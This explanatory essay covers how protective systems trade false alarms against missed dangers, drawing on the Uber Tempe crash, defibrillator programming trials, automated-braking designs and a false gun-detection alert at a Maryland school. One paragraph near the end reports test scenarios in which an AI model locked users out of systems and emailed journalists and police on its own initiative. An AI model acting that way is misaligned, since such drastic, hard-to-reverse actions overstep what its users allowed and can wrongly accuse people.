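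A moving car has a deadline, which Wald's test does not account for. While the car can still stop in time, waiting for another reading does little harm. After that, each further reading delays braking and would make any crash worse, so a reading is worth taking only if it is informative enough to justify the delay.

The example also assumes that the readings are independent, which is a large simplification. A shadow that looks like an obstacle in one camera frame will probably look like one in the next. If all four readings repeated the same mistake, they would provide only as much evidence as one, and the chance of an obstacle would be 0.01% instead of 9%. Waiting is most useful when later readings could expose the error, for example because they come from a different kind of sensor or the car's view of the shadow has changed.

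### The smoke-detector principle

Even after four readings, the car in the example would make ten needless stops for every justified one. This is not necessarily a fault. Nesse (2018) argues in *The smoke detector principle* that a well-designed protective system can produce many false alarms, as a smoke detector does when somebody burns toast.

Nesse writes about the body's defences, such as pain, fever, coughing and panic. Suppose an animal hears a noise that might be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories, and being attacked does harm equivalent to losing 10,000. If running gives complete protection, the animal should run whenever the chance of a lion is greater than 100/10,000, or 1%.

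This is the same threshold rule. Nesse divides the loss from responding, *F*, by the loss from an attack, *F* + *B*. The second term includes *F* because an animal that runs from a real lion still uses the 100 calories.

Nesse concludes that 99% of the animal's flights will be false alarms and that this is normal. That figure applies only to noises at the threshold for fleeing. Some noises will be much more likely to come from a lion, so the share of false alarms among all flights should be lower. His main point still holds, because an animal that never ran needlessly would almost certainly be ignoring some real lions.

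*The “Clinician’s illusion” and the epidemiology, diagnosis and treatment of depressive disorders* recounts an example from Nesse and colleagues in which an impala hears a sound behind a bush, too loud for a mouse but not clearly a lion. With enough time, the impala could investigate before choosing a response. Panic saves time by letting it prepare before it knows what made the sound. Similarly, a protective reflex makes a car brake before the software has finished identifying the object.

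The principle also explains why doctors can often suppress a fever or a cough safely. Many of these responses are stronger than they need to be, so the patient usually loses nothing. Occasionally the response is necessary, and Nesse mentions patients who develop pneumonia because doctors suppressed their coughing too much after surgery.

### When false alarms are not cheap

Nesse limits the smoke detector principle to cases where responding does little harm, failing to respond to a real danger does great harm, and it is uncertain whether the danger is present. A household smoke detector meets these conditions because it only makes a noise. If it also sprayed water, false alarms would damage the kitchen, and its makers would need to set a higher threshold.

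*Cytokine storms, evolution and COVID-19* cites an argument by Nesse and Jay Schulkin that inflammation does little harm compared with the catastrophe an inadequate response could allow. But immune responses sometimes overshoot and injure the patient. Corticosteroids, which dampen the immune response, help adults with severe COVID-19. Most other drugs that alter the response in severe infections have failed or done harm, which suggests that harmful overreactions are less common than many people suppose. A strong immune response may therefore be worth the harm it does in most infections, but not in some of the worst ones.

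Repeating the check creates another difficulty. Suppose the car in the example makes one four-reading check every second. It would meet a real obstacle about once in 28 hours of driving and make a needless emergency stop about every three hours. This satisfies the threshold rule, because ten needless stops cause 10 units of harm and the one justified stop prevents 50. But few drivers would tolerate so many needless stops, and those who switch the system off lose its benefit.

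The standard calculation treats each false alarm as if it were the first. But an animal that flees loses time it needs for eating, so fleeing can do it more harm as its energy reserves run down. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls*, a study of animals that listen to other species' warnings, adapts the standard model to account for depleted reserves. False alarms similarly wear down people's trust in a machine that relies on them to respond.

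A small loss of trust can raise the threshold a lot. Suppose each false alarm makes staff one percentage point less likely to respond to each of the next ten real ones, and each response averts 50 units of harm. The false alarm then causes 10 × 0.01 × 50 = 5 units of harm through missed responses, plus the one unit it causes directly. This raises *F* from 1 to 6 and the threshold from 2% to about 11%. The slower responses researchers filmed in Philadelphia suggest the effect is real, but nobody has measured it precisely enough to set a threshold this way.

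The impala is harmed both when it flees needlessly and when it fails to flee, so evolution can balance one error against the other. But a carmaker, like the makers of hospital monitors, suffers little from its products' false alarms, so the threshold that is best for the company may not be best for everybody on the road.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo being tested by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator was in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs how the software handled the last few seconds before the collision.

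| Seconds before impact | Speed | Software's classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
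| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the woman in plenty of time. But each time the software reclassified her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she would go. A newly classified object had no history, so the software often treated it as stationary. If the classification stayed the same for a moment, the software treated her as travelling along the road like other traffic, and it never predicted that she would walk across.

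In a sequential test, a confusing reading should lower the odds or leave them roughly unchanged. Uber's software instead discarded the evidence of the pedestrian's motion and started tracking her afresh. However it classified her, as a vehicle, a bicycle or something unknown, her successive positions would have shown an object moving across the road towards the car's lane. Cruise's software made a related mistake in 2023, when it lost track of a pedestrian and the car then started moving again with her underneath.

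The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to suppress hard braking for one second in such cases, so that it could check that the hazard was real and look for another path, or the operator could take over. Uber said it added the delay out of concern that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres.

Uber had good reason to worry about the drivers behind its test cars. In the 18 months before the crash, the cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. NTSB does not say how many of these followed needless braking.

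However, the software delayed for a full second to check when every tenth of a second mattered. It had more than four seconds before that when checking would have done little harm, but it failed to use most of the evidence from that time.

The delay was also a poor way to involve the operator, because the car gave no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact. Even an alert at the start of the delay would have left her less time than people typically need to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. The operator had been looking down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds, and the NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and begin to respond.

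After that second, the software still did not brake hard, because Uber had programmed it to use maximum braking only if this would prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise, it was to sound an alert and slow the car gradually. In the threshold rule, this sets *B* to zero as soon as a crash becomes unavoidable, which is plainly wrong when a slower impact could save someone's life.

Removing the one-second delay would not have been enough by itself. The software also limited how quickly braking could increase, to 5 m/s² per second, so reaching its maximum of 7 m/s² would have taken 1.4 seconds. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, braking under that limit from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 to about 35 mph. With the limit Uber adopted later, which is four times higher, the car would have hit her at about 23 mph if she had still been in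 its path.

The Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the crash, but Uber's system switched it off because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real results would probably have been worse. Volvo's system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only slightly earlier than Uber's software detected the emergency, so most of its advantage came from braking hard straight away.

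After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when its classification changed and to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman. If the original software had updated its predictions better, it would not have needed to make a last-second decision.

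Uber also phased out the delay and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and reported no increase in false alarms. This suggests that the delay had been unnecessary, but the evidence is limited because Uber was by then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. The better tracking may also have prevented false alarms that the delay would once have caught.

### Waiting before a shock

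An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) is a device in the chest that monitors the heart and treats dangerously fast rhythms. It usually tries pacing first, sending a burst of small electrical pulses that is normally painless, and gives a shock if pacing fails. Doctors program how fast the heart must beat, and for how long, before the device acts.

For years, doctors preferred to program implantable defibrillators with low thresholds and short delays. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* explains that they thought fast treatment was necessary to prevent sudden death, although it increased the number of inappropriate shocks. Their preference followed the smoke-detector principle, even though this device's false alarms are painful.

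MADIT-RIT, a randomised trial published in 2012, tested the alternative. It divided 1,500 patients at high risk of a dangerous heart rhythm into three groups of about 500. The American College of Cardiology's *Review of Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality with ICD Programming (MADIT-RIT)* (2014) describes the settings and results. In the table, treatment is inappropriate if the patient did not have the kind of rhythm the device is meant to treat.

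| | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait at 170–199 beats per minute | 2.5 s | No treatment | 60 s |
| Wait at 200–249 | 1 s | 2.5 s | 12 s |
| Wait at 250 or more | 1 s | 2.5 s | 2.5 s |
| Patients with inappropriate pacing | 104 | 20 | 25 |
| Patients with inappropriate shocks | 31 | 14 | 15 |
| Patients with appropriate pacing | 111 | 38 | 20 |
| Deaths | 34 | 16 | 21 |

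Raising the threshold and lengthening the delay each cut the risk of a first inappropriate treatment by more than three-quarters. Neither significantly increased fainting, the most obvious danger of waiting too long, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase.

The risk of death was 55% lower in the high-rate group than in the conventional group, with a 95% confidence interval from 15% to 76% lower. In the delayed group it was 44% lower, but the interval ran from 70% lower to 2% higher, so that difference could be due to chance.

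Appropriate pacing also fell sharply, but this was not necessarily harmful, because many fast rhythms end by themselves. *State of the art of ICD programming* reports that in an earlier trial, 34% of fast episodes in patients assigned to shocks ended while the device was charging, which typically took 3.3 seconds. Waiting therefore gives the device more evidence about the rhythm and gives the heart time to recover. Some problems in traffic also correct themselves, since a car that drifts towards the lane line often drifts back. This could not happen in the braking example, where the obstacle was either there or not.

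The delayed settings also use shorter waits for more dangerous heart rhythms, as a good alarm delay does. A patient may tolerate a rhythm of 180 beats per minute for a minute, but one above 250 can quickly stop the heart from pumping properly.

### Did fewer needless treatments save lives?

Cardiovascular Business' *AHA* reports that the trial's investigators suggested the survival benefit might come from less damage to the heart muscle, but cautioned that there had been few deaths. The trial is therefore not firm evidence that needless shocks were killing patients.

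Inappropriate shocks are unlikely to explain the whole difference in deaths. The high-rate group had 18 fewer deaths than the conventional group, but only 17 fewer patients had inappropriate shocks. The shocks could account for the whole difference only if practically every patient who was spared one would otherwise have died.

Inappropriate pacing might explain more of the difference in deaths, because 84 fewer patients received it. The American College of Cardiology's review raises the possibility that such pacing is more harmful than doctors had thought. *Mortality reduction in relation to implantable cardioverter defibrillator programming* (Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues, 2014) found that patients who received any inappropriate treatment had 2.6 times the risk of death of those who received none. If the treatment caused all of that increase and patients who received none had a 4% risk,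 sparing 84 patients would prevent about five deaths, still far fewer than 18.

Even five may be too many, since sicker hearts tend to produce more abnormal rhythms and so receive more treatment. Ruwald and colleagues found an even stronger association for appropriate shocks, at 6.3 times the risk. Those shocks probably saved some lives, so much of the association must reflect how ill the patients were. Patients who received only appropriate pacing had no higher risk than the others. Conventional programming still predicted death after the researchers accounted for the treatments patients received, so another mechanism, or luck, probably contributed.

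Other trials also support waiting. *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies*, a review, describes three randomised trials in which longer detection times reduced unnecessary treatment without making patients less safe. Combined analyses of those trials found lower mortality and no increase in fainting. De Sensi, Baratta and Limbruno (2026), in *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?*, report that longer detection times reduced treatments by 37% in ADVANCE III, one of the later trials. It seems well established that ICDs can safely wait longer than they used to, and some patients probably live longer as a result. The apparent halving of deaths in MADIT-RIT probably overstates the benefit.

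Waiting does harm some patients. The review of ICD treatment mentions case reports of slow abnormal rhythms that went undetected and led to worsening heart failure or acute liver failure. These cases don't overturn the trials, but they show that the best setting on average can be wrong for a particular patient.

The device may also lose the signal while it counts. In ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that kills within minutes, the electrical waves vary in size and the device can miss some of them. Okubo, Matsuzaki and colleagues (2024) warn in *Utility of using far‐field R‐wave signals* that missed waves are more likely to delay treatment when detection times are longer. They describe an 82-year-old man whose device failed to detect fibrillation and kept trying to pace his heart.

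A backup algorithm then detected that a second sensing channel had recorded no heartbeat for more than two seconds. It cut the number of fast beats required for a shock from 12 to 6 and skipped any further pacing. The shock restored his normal rhythm. A single case is weak evidence of how often the algorithm helps, but the design is sensible. A failing signal is a reason to doubt that the patient is well, so the device should not treat missing beats as evidence that the danger has passed.

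### False obstacles that vanish

For cars, checking first helps most if false obstacles disappear quickly. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) inserted false obstacles into a driving simulation. The simulated car made an emergency stop whenever the time to collision fell below a fixed limit, without checking how long the obstacle had been there.

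In highway driving, the false obstacles triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of runs. In 72.6% of those cases, the obstacle lasted less than 0.3 seconds. After 38.7% of the false stops, the gap between vehicles fell below 1.2 seconds, which would leave a following driver little time to react.

The researchers then required an obstacle to appear in at least three consecutive frames before the car could make an emergency stop. This reduced false emergency braking by 63.7%. The result suggests that a very short check can remove most false stops, but it depends on how long the researchers made the inserted obstacles last. If real shadows and bridges register as obstacles for a whole second, a three-frame rule will do much less.

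Requiring detections in consecutive frames can also delay braking for a real obstacle. If a sensor takes ten frames a second and detects the obstacle in 90% of them, getting three detections in a row takes 3.7 frames on average, or about 0.4 seconds. If heavy rain reduces detection to 50%, the average rises to 14 frames, or 1.4 seconds, because every missed frame restarts the count. The golf cart's radar had the same weakness because it also needed three updates in a row.

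ICD makers use a less strict rule. In PREPARE, a study that came before MADIT-RIT, the devices required at least 30 of the last 40 beats to be fast, so they could still detect a fast rhythm if they missed a few beats. A car could similarly require an obstacle to appear in three of the last five frames. This would let through slightly more false obstacles but be much less likely to miss a real one that disappears for a frame or two.

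The simulation also shows that restarting the count can be dangerous. When the software stopped detecting the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds, it treated the vehicle as new when it reappeared. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and the car crashed in 27.3% of highway runs, compared with none of the normal highway runs. Slowing the car whenever its view of the road became unstable reduced the crash rate to 9.4%, but journeys took 6.8% longer.

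## Making protective actions milder and reversible

A machine that detects a possible danger can respond with something between doing nothing and making an emergency stop. A car that slows gently does little harm if the danger turns out not to be real, and it can regain its speed within seconds.

Reversible actions have a similar advantage. A robotaxi that stays still after hitting something can move later, but if it drives over a person, nobody can undo that. Reversibility only helps if the action is reversed in time, however, and a robotaxi waiting in a queue for remote assistance may block a junction long after the danger has passed.

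### Braking gently and early

AEB usually brakes when the time to collision falls below one or two seconds. *Vision Zero* points out that this rule doesn't account for what the car ahead might do next. A car travelling at 10 m/s behind one doing 9.99 m/s could close to within about two centimetres before a two-second limit triggered the brakes.

The paper is from Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance cameras and software. It proposes an alternative called automatic preventive braking. The car starts to slow as soon as it is too close to stop safely if the car ahead brakes hard, and it stops slowing once the gap is long enough again.

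The braking also builds up gradually. Engineers call the rate at which acceleration changes jerk, and passengers feel a high value as a jolt. If a car travelling at speed *v* increases its braking at a steady rate *j* until it reaches a maximum *a*, then

stopping distance = *v*²/(2*a*) + *va*/(2*j*) − *a*³/(24*j*²).

The first term is the distance the car would need if it braked at the maximum from the start. The other two terms add up to the extra distance it covers while the braking builds up.

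Suppose the braking increases by 2 m/s² every second, up to 4 m/s², which is about half as hard as an emergency stop. The table shows how much speed the car would lose by braking for a false obstacle before the software corrected itself.

| Duration of the false obstacle | Gradual braking | Immediate braking at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 0.2 mph | 5 mph |
| 1 s | 2 mph | 18 mph |
| 3 s | 18 mph | 54 mph |

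Because most false activations would do little harm, the threshold rule allows the car to act on weaker evidence and so miss fewer real hazards. Mobileye's engineers say the system could also operate at high speeds, where a false emergency stop is most dangerous.

The argument is sound for brief errors but weaker for long ones. A false obstacle that lasts three seconds would slow the car about as much as the worst slowdowns Tesla owners typically described. A lower threshold would also make such events more frequent, so drivers might still switch the system off.

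Gentle braking also needs a lot of room. At 30 m/s (67 mph), the car in the example takes 142 metres to stop, while a car ahead that brakes at 8 m/s² takes 56. The driver would have to stay 86 metres back, or nearly three seconds, to keep the system from intervening. If the driver left the usual two seconds, the car would slow down, and other drivers would probably move into the larger gap. If the car instead reached a braking rate of 6 m/s² within 0.6 seconds, the required gap would shrink to 28 metres, but a false obstacle detected for one second would slow the car by 9 mph instead of 2.

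Gentle braking alone fails when a hazard appears at short range. In the earlier example of a robotaxi travelling at 20 mph with a child eight metres ahead, an emergency stop takes 5.7 metres, but with the gentle settings the car would still be doing about 18 mph when it reached the child. Gentle braking therefore has to be a first stage, with hard braking in reserve. Used this way, it can shorten the total stopping distance. If a car at 30 m/s spends two seconds checking and then makes an emergency stop, it covers 116 metres in total, but only 100 if it slows gently during the check.

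Mobileye's engineers estimate that preventive braking would eliminate roughly 99% of front-to-rear crashes. They compare this with an IIHS finding that cars with collision warnings and AEB have 64% fewer front-to-rear crashes with injuries. The IIHS figure comes from real crashes, whereas the 99% is a projection by a company that stands to sell the product. The projection assumes the system would fail in fewer than one in 100 dangerous situations.

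### Requiring sensors to agree

A car can also avoid needless stops by braking only when two sensors both detect an obstacle, but it then misses more real obstacles. A third sensor allows a compromise, in which the car brakes if any two of the three detect one.

If each sensor misses a share *q* of real obstacles and the sensors' errors are independent, the two-of-three rule misses 3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³ of them. The table again assumes that each sensor misses 5% of real obstacles and reports a nonexistent one in 1 of every 1,000 harmless scenes. The last two columns add shared faults, assuming that 1 real obstacle in 100 is invisible to every sensor, perhaps because of heavy spray, and that 1 harmless scene in 10,000 makes them all report a nonexistent obstacle.

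| Rule for braking | Missed, independent errors | False reports per million scenes, independent errors | Missed, with shared faults | False reports per million scenes, with shared faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two | 0.25% | About 2,000 | 1.2% | About 2,100 |
| Both of two | 9.75% | 1 | 10.7% | 101 |
| Two of three | 0.73% | 3 | 1.7% | 103 |

If the sensors' errors are independent, requiring two of three sensors to report an obstacle is clearly the best rule. It misses less than a tenth as many obstacles as requiring both of two sensors to report one, and it makes hardly any false reports. The shared faults raise each sensor's false reports by only about a tenth, but they make the two-of-three rule's false reports 34 times as common. Adding more sensors of the same kinds would not help, because the remaining errors are mostly ones that all the sensors make together.

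Shared faults are also hard to find by testing. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety methods behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In an example with simplified numbers, each sensor encounters 1,000 pedestrians. The camera misses none, the lidar misses one and the radar misses two. If the sensors' errors are independent, a two-of-three vote would fail about 1.1 times in 100,000 encounters. Testing only the complete car would require about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate, 100 times as many encounters as testing the sensors separately.

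The saving depends on the sensors' errors being independent, which Werling and colleagues assume for a first analysis. A test large enough to measure each sensor's errors can easily be too small to reveal the errors they share. For example, if one encounter in 10,000 blinded all three sensors, the vote would fail about ten times as often as estimated, but a test of 1,000 encounters would have a 90% chance of including no such case.

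Requiring sensors to agree is also a mistake when each one misses something different. In *The Safety Shell*, Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues (2023) simulated a car with two perception systems. One missed a pedestrian in the car's lane, and the other missed a vehicle in the next lane. A car that reacted only to obstacles detected by both systems would have ignored the pedestrian and the vehicle. None of the designs in the study required such agreement, and every design with at least two perception systems avoided a crash.

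### Choosing between driving plans

Those designs check the car's plan instead of voting on each obstacle. In the simplest design, a main system plans the car's path, and a safety monitor with its own perception checks that path. If the monitor predicts a collision, it switches off the main system and makes an emergency stop. This guards against the main system's mistakes, but a single ghost obstacle in the monitor's data can stop the car.

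The Safety Shell uses two or three complete driving systems. A program called the arbiter compares every system's plan with the surroundings as each system perceives them. It then calculates how long the car could follow its current plan before it would have to make an emergency stop. In the tests, the arbiter used that time as follows:

1. With more than 1.5 seconds left, the car generally kept to its current plan, which gave the software time to correct an error.
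2. At 1.5 seconds, the arbiter could switch to the second system if that system had a safe plan. A slower third system became an option at one second.
3. At 0.4 seconds, if there was still no safe alternative, the car made an emergency stop.

Hanselaar and colleagues tested how several designs responded when the second system or monitor detected a pedestrian who did not exist. They ran the tests at speeds from 18 to 56 mph, with the nonexistent pedestrian either in the car's lane or crossing the road as the car turned left. The table shows how often the car completed its journey in reasonable time and its peak braking, averaged over the speeds.

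| Design | Journeys completed, ghost in lane | Journeys completed, ghost at turn | Peak braking in lane | Peak braking at turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor, emergency stop | 0% | 0% | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² |
| Two monitors, prescribed braking | 0% | 89% | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² |
| One planner, limited to space that both perception systems rate as clear | 100% | 100% | 0.6 m/s² | 3.5 m/s² |
| Safety Shell, two or three systems | 100% | 100% | 0.2 m/s² | 3.6 m/s² |

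The harder braking at the turn had little to do with the ghost, because a car with no monitor braked about as hard at the same turn. The two better designs let the car go round the ghost instead of stopping.

That is easier on an empty simulated road than in traffic, where the space beside the car may contain a cyclist. The tests also put the ghost only in the second system. If the main system detected a ghost and planned to brake, the other systems would probably judge that plan safe unless they predicted a rear-end collision. The arbiter would then let the car brake needlessly. The Safety Shell therefore seems better at preventing needless stops triggered by a monitor than phantom braking by the main system.

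The two-system Safety Shell crashed in every run in which both perception systems missed the same pedestrian or vehicle, as did the other designs with two perception systems. The three-system version never crashed in those tests, but the researchers had not given its third system the fault. They caution against generalising from a limited set of simulations to all driving.

Later designs also try to avoid stopping the car at the first disagreement. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) describes a design that, like the Safety Shell, switches to a safer system. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), the car first continues along the last path it planned, then falls back on a prepared fail-safe path, and makes an emergency stop only as a last resort. Continuing along the last planned path suits a momentary glitch but would be dangerous after a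 collision, when that path may no longer fit the car's surroundings.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) improves on an earlier monitor that could only order a full stop. The new monitor first sends the obstacle's location to the main planner and requests a new plan, and it brakes only if that plan is also unsafe. It also uses the main system's lane detection to decide how strongly to respond. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, eases off the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores anything further away.

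Bansal and colleagues prove that these changes preserve the earlier monitor's guarantee that the car, if it stays below a calculated speed, will not hit an obstacle the main system has missed. The proof assumes that the sensors work, that the lane detection is correct and that obstacles are stationary. It would not have covered the woman in Tempe, because she was walking across the road. While she was in the next lane, the monitor would only have eased off the accelerator, leaving all the hard braking for the last second and a half.

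### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

A car can cancel its own braking by releasing the brakes, but a machine's alarm is harder to cancel once several people have started responding to it.

On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating crisps with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, while waiting for a ride home from football practice. Omnilert software, which searches images from the school's cameras for guns, flagged what Allen was holding. The timeline below comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

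| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Police approached with guns drawn and ordered the teenagers to the ground. WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* reports that officers handcuffed and searched Allen, then looked at the image together, and several concluded it looked more like a bag than a weapon. Allen and three friends allege in a complaint filed in November 2026 that officers handcuffed and searched all four of them.

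The cancellation came 17 minutes before the first officer arrived, which left plenty of time to call off the response. Under the school system's procedure, only its safety department should pass an alert to the police, and principals receive alerts and cancellations only for their information. But The Banner, a local news outlet, reports that 15 people received this alert, ten of them in the police department, and any of them could have passed it on by phone.

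Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that the design of the messages could contribute to such a mistake. The alert arrived as a text message with a link to the video, and the cancellation came as a separate text. Someone who enlarged the image on a phone could overlook the cancellation. The principal reported noticing it only after watching the video, trying to reach safety staff and hearing from police that the school grounds were clear.

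The students blame people more than message design. Lawyers' Committee's *Omnilert*, a page by the civil rights group that represents them, relays the complaint's claim that the principal sent the school's officer a screenshot without checking whether the alert was still active. It also alleges that Omnilert's reviewers missed the error before forwarding the alert. The two accounts of the principal's actions are compatible. A screenshot does not change when somebody cancels the original alert, which would explain how the cancellation got lost.

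The superintendent said the program had worked as intended by signalling an alert for people to check. The police said the officers had responded appropriately "based on the information provided at the time". That may fairly describe the officers' conduct, but it is a poor defence of the wider system, because the police representative had helped cancel the alert before anyone called the precinct.

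People also disagree about what triggered the software. Omnilert's spokesperson blamed the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way Allen held it, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun*. The inspector general attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand and found no racial bias, since the software does not consider race. Allen's grandfather still believes that bias played a part. He asked whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if the teenagers had been white, which a finding about the software does not answer.

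### Making a cancellation stick

In this system, nearly every alert should end in a cancellation. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports the inspector general's finding that Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the schools over two years, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. If both figures cover the same alerts, the police were needed for fewer than one in 2,500 of the flagged objects. The other flags were not all errors, since some objects were replica weapons or items worth a closer look. But with so few alerts requiring the police, cancellations have to work almost every time.

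Raising the gun-detection software's alert threshold would reduce alerts but could also make it miss guns. A student injured in a fatal shooting at a Nashville school in January 2025 is suing Omnilert, alleging that its software failed to detect the gunman's handgun. The claim has not been proven in court.

Sending alerts to fewer people would be safer. If each recipient has a 5% chance of overlooking a cancellation and acting on the alert, the chance that at least one does so is 54% with 15 recipients and 14% with three. The inspector general recommended that the school system review how many people receive alerts, and that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format.

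These changes would not stop people from spreading an inactive alert by screenshot or phone call. The Lawyers' Committee proposes that cancellations go automatically into the police dispatch system, and that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending officers. This is probably the most useful of the proposals, because it works however the report reaches the police. The check would also take only seconds, so it would barely delay officers if the gun is real.

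The group's proposal that designated reviewers must agree before anyone overrides a cancellation is riskier. Reviewers can also be wrong, and a principal who can see a real gun should not have to wait for their permission to call the police. The rule would be safer if it applied only to reports based on the cancelled image, not to anything a person had witnessed.

The police response could also have been milder. If the officers had studied the image before approaching, they might have reached the same conclusion their colleagues did afterwards and kept their guns holstered. Removing the handcuffs did not undo the harm. A month later, Allen was in therapy and avoided the benches where the police had found him.

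### Drastic steps by software agents

Software agents can take protective actions that are even harder to reverse. Anthropic's Claude 4 system card (May 2025), a report on pre-release testing, describes scenarios in which Claude Opus 4 could run commands on a computer, had instructions to take initiative, and came across serious wrongdoing by its users. The model frequently locked users out of systems or sent mass emails to journalists and law enforcement. Anthropic warned that such interventions could misfire if the model had incomplete or misleading information. The emails are harder to undo than the lockouts, which an administrator can reverse, because journalists may already have read the accusation. Stopping work and explaining the concern to someone with the authority to investigate would be milder, although this does little good if that person is the wrongdoer.

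## Measuring whether a protective system does more good than harm

A milder action does less harm in a false alarm but may also prevent less harm when the danger is real. To judge whether this trade-off is worthwhile, an evaluation needs to count the dangers the system averted, its needless actions, the harm it caused, and its exposure (the miles, patient-days or decisions over which these occurred).

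Averted dangers are hard to count because a crash that never happened leaves no police report. Someone has to judge which of the system's actions were needless, and the police may record harm the system caused as another driver's mistake. Exposure is usually the easiest to measure, but companies do not always publish it.

The unit of exposure can change which car looks better. Suppose one car makes ten needless stops in 10,000 miles of motorway driving and another makes ten in 1,000 miles of city driving. The second car stops needlessly ten times as often per mile. But if it passed 50 times as many cyclists and parked cars per mile, it made fewer needless stops per decision. Engineers comparing software may prefer the rate per decision, but the rate per mile is more useful to the people who share the road with the car.

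### When false braking counts for nothing

Leaving out one of the four counts can make a dangerous design look safe. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical car driving at constant speed along a straight, one-lane road where stationary obstacles occasionally appear. The paper calculates the car's collision rate by multiplying the number of obstacles per kilometre by the chance that the car fails to brake in time. If there is less than one obstacle per 100 km and the car fails to brake in time for fewer than one in 1,000, it has less than one collision per 100,000 km, the paper's example of a safety target.

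The calculation leaves out needless braking. Vaicenavicius and colleagues write that such braking might make the car "functionally useless, but never unsafe". That is true on their imaginary road, where no traffic follows the car, and they do not claim the example is realistic.

Suppose the same car makes one needless emergency stop per 1,000 km on a real road, and in one stop out of 50 the driver behind is too close to avoid a crash. Those stops add two collisions per 100,000 km, twice the target, yet the car would pass under the original calculation. Leaving out the harm from false braking also affects design. The lowest available threshold then looks best, because every extra detection counts in the car's favour.

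### Official tests of false braking

The American standard for AEB, FMVSS 127, limits false braking. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* sets out two tests, both at 80 km/h (50 mph). In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks. In the other, it drives between two parked dummy cars whose nearest front wheels are 4.5 metres apart.

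Testers run each scene with and without the driver braking. The car fails if its software adds 0.25 g or more of deceleration beyond what the driver's braking produces. Testers may also switch on adaptive cruise control, so the tests could catch some of its false braking too.

Both scenes are plausible triggers for phantom braking, but the test conditions exclude many others. The track is straight and dry, and the car never passes under a bridge or an overhead sign. Testers do not drive in rain or fog or towards a low sun, and they keep other objects at least 7.4 metres from the car's path. These limits make the test repeatable, but a car that brakes for every overpass could still pass it.

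The deceleration limit is fairly generous too. A car could needlessly lose 16 mph in three seconds and still pass, because that is just under 0.25 g. The limit makes sense as protection against rear-end crashes, since an attentive driver behind can match such gentle braking, but it would also allow the milder slowdowns that alarmed many Tesla owners and led them to complain.

The tests for real hazards are much broader. The car must avoid touching stopped, slower and braking vehicles at various speeds up to 100 km/h, and pedestrians in daylight and darkness. NHTSA issued the standard in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), which also describes carmakers' objections. Several said that avoiding all contact at high speed would force cars to brake earlier, when the driver might still steer round the hazard, and so cause more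 false activations. Honda said its systems would have to brake at a point when they recognised objects much less reliably.

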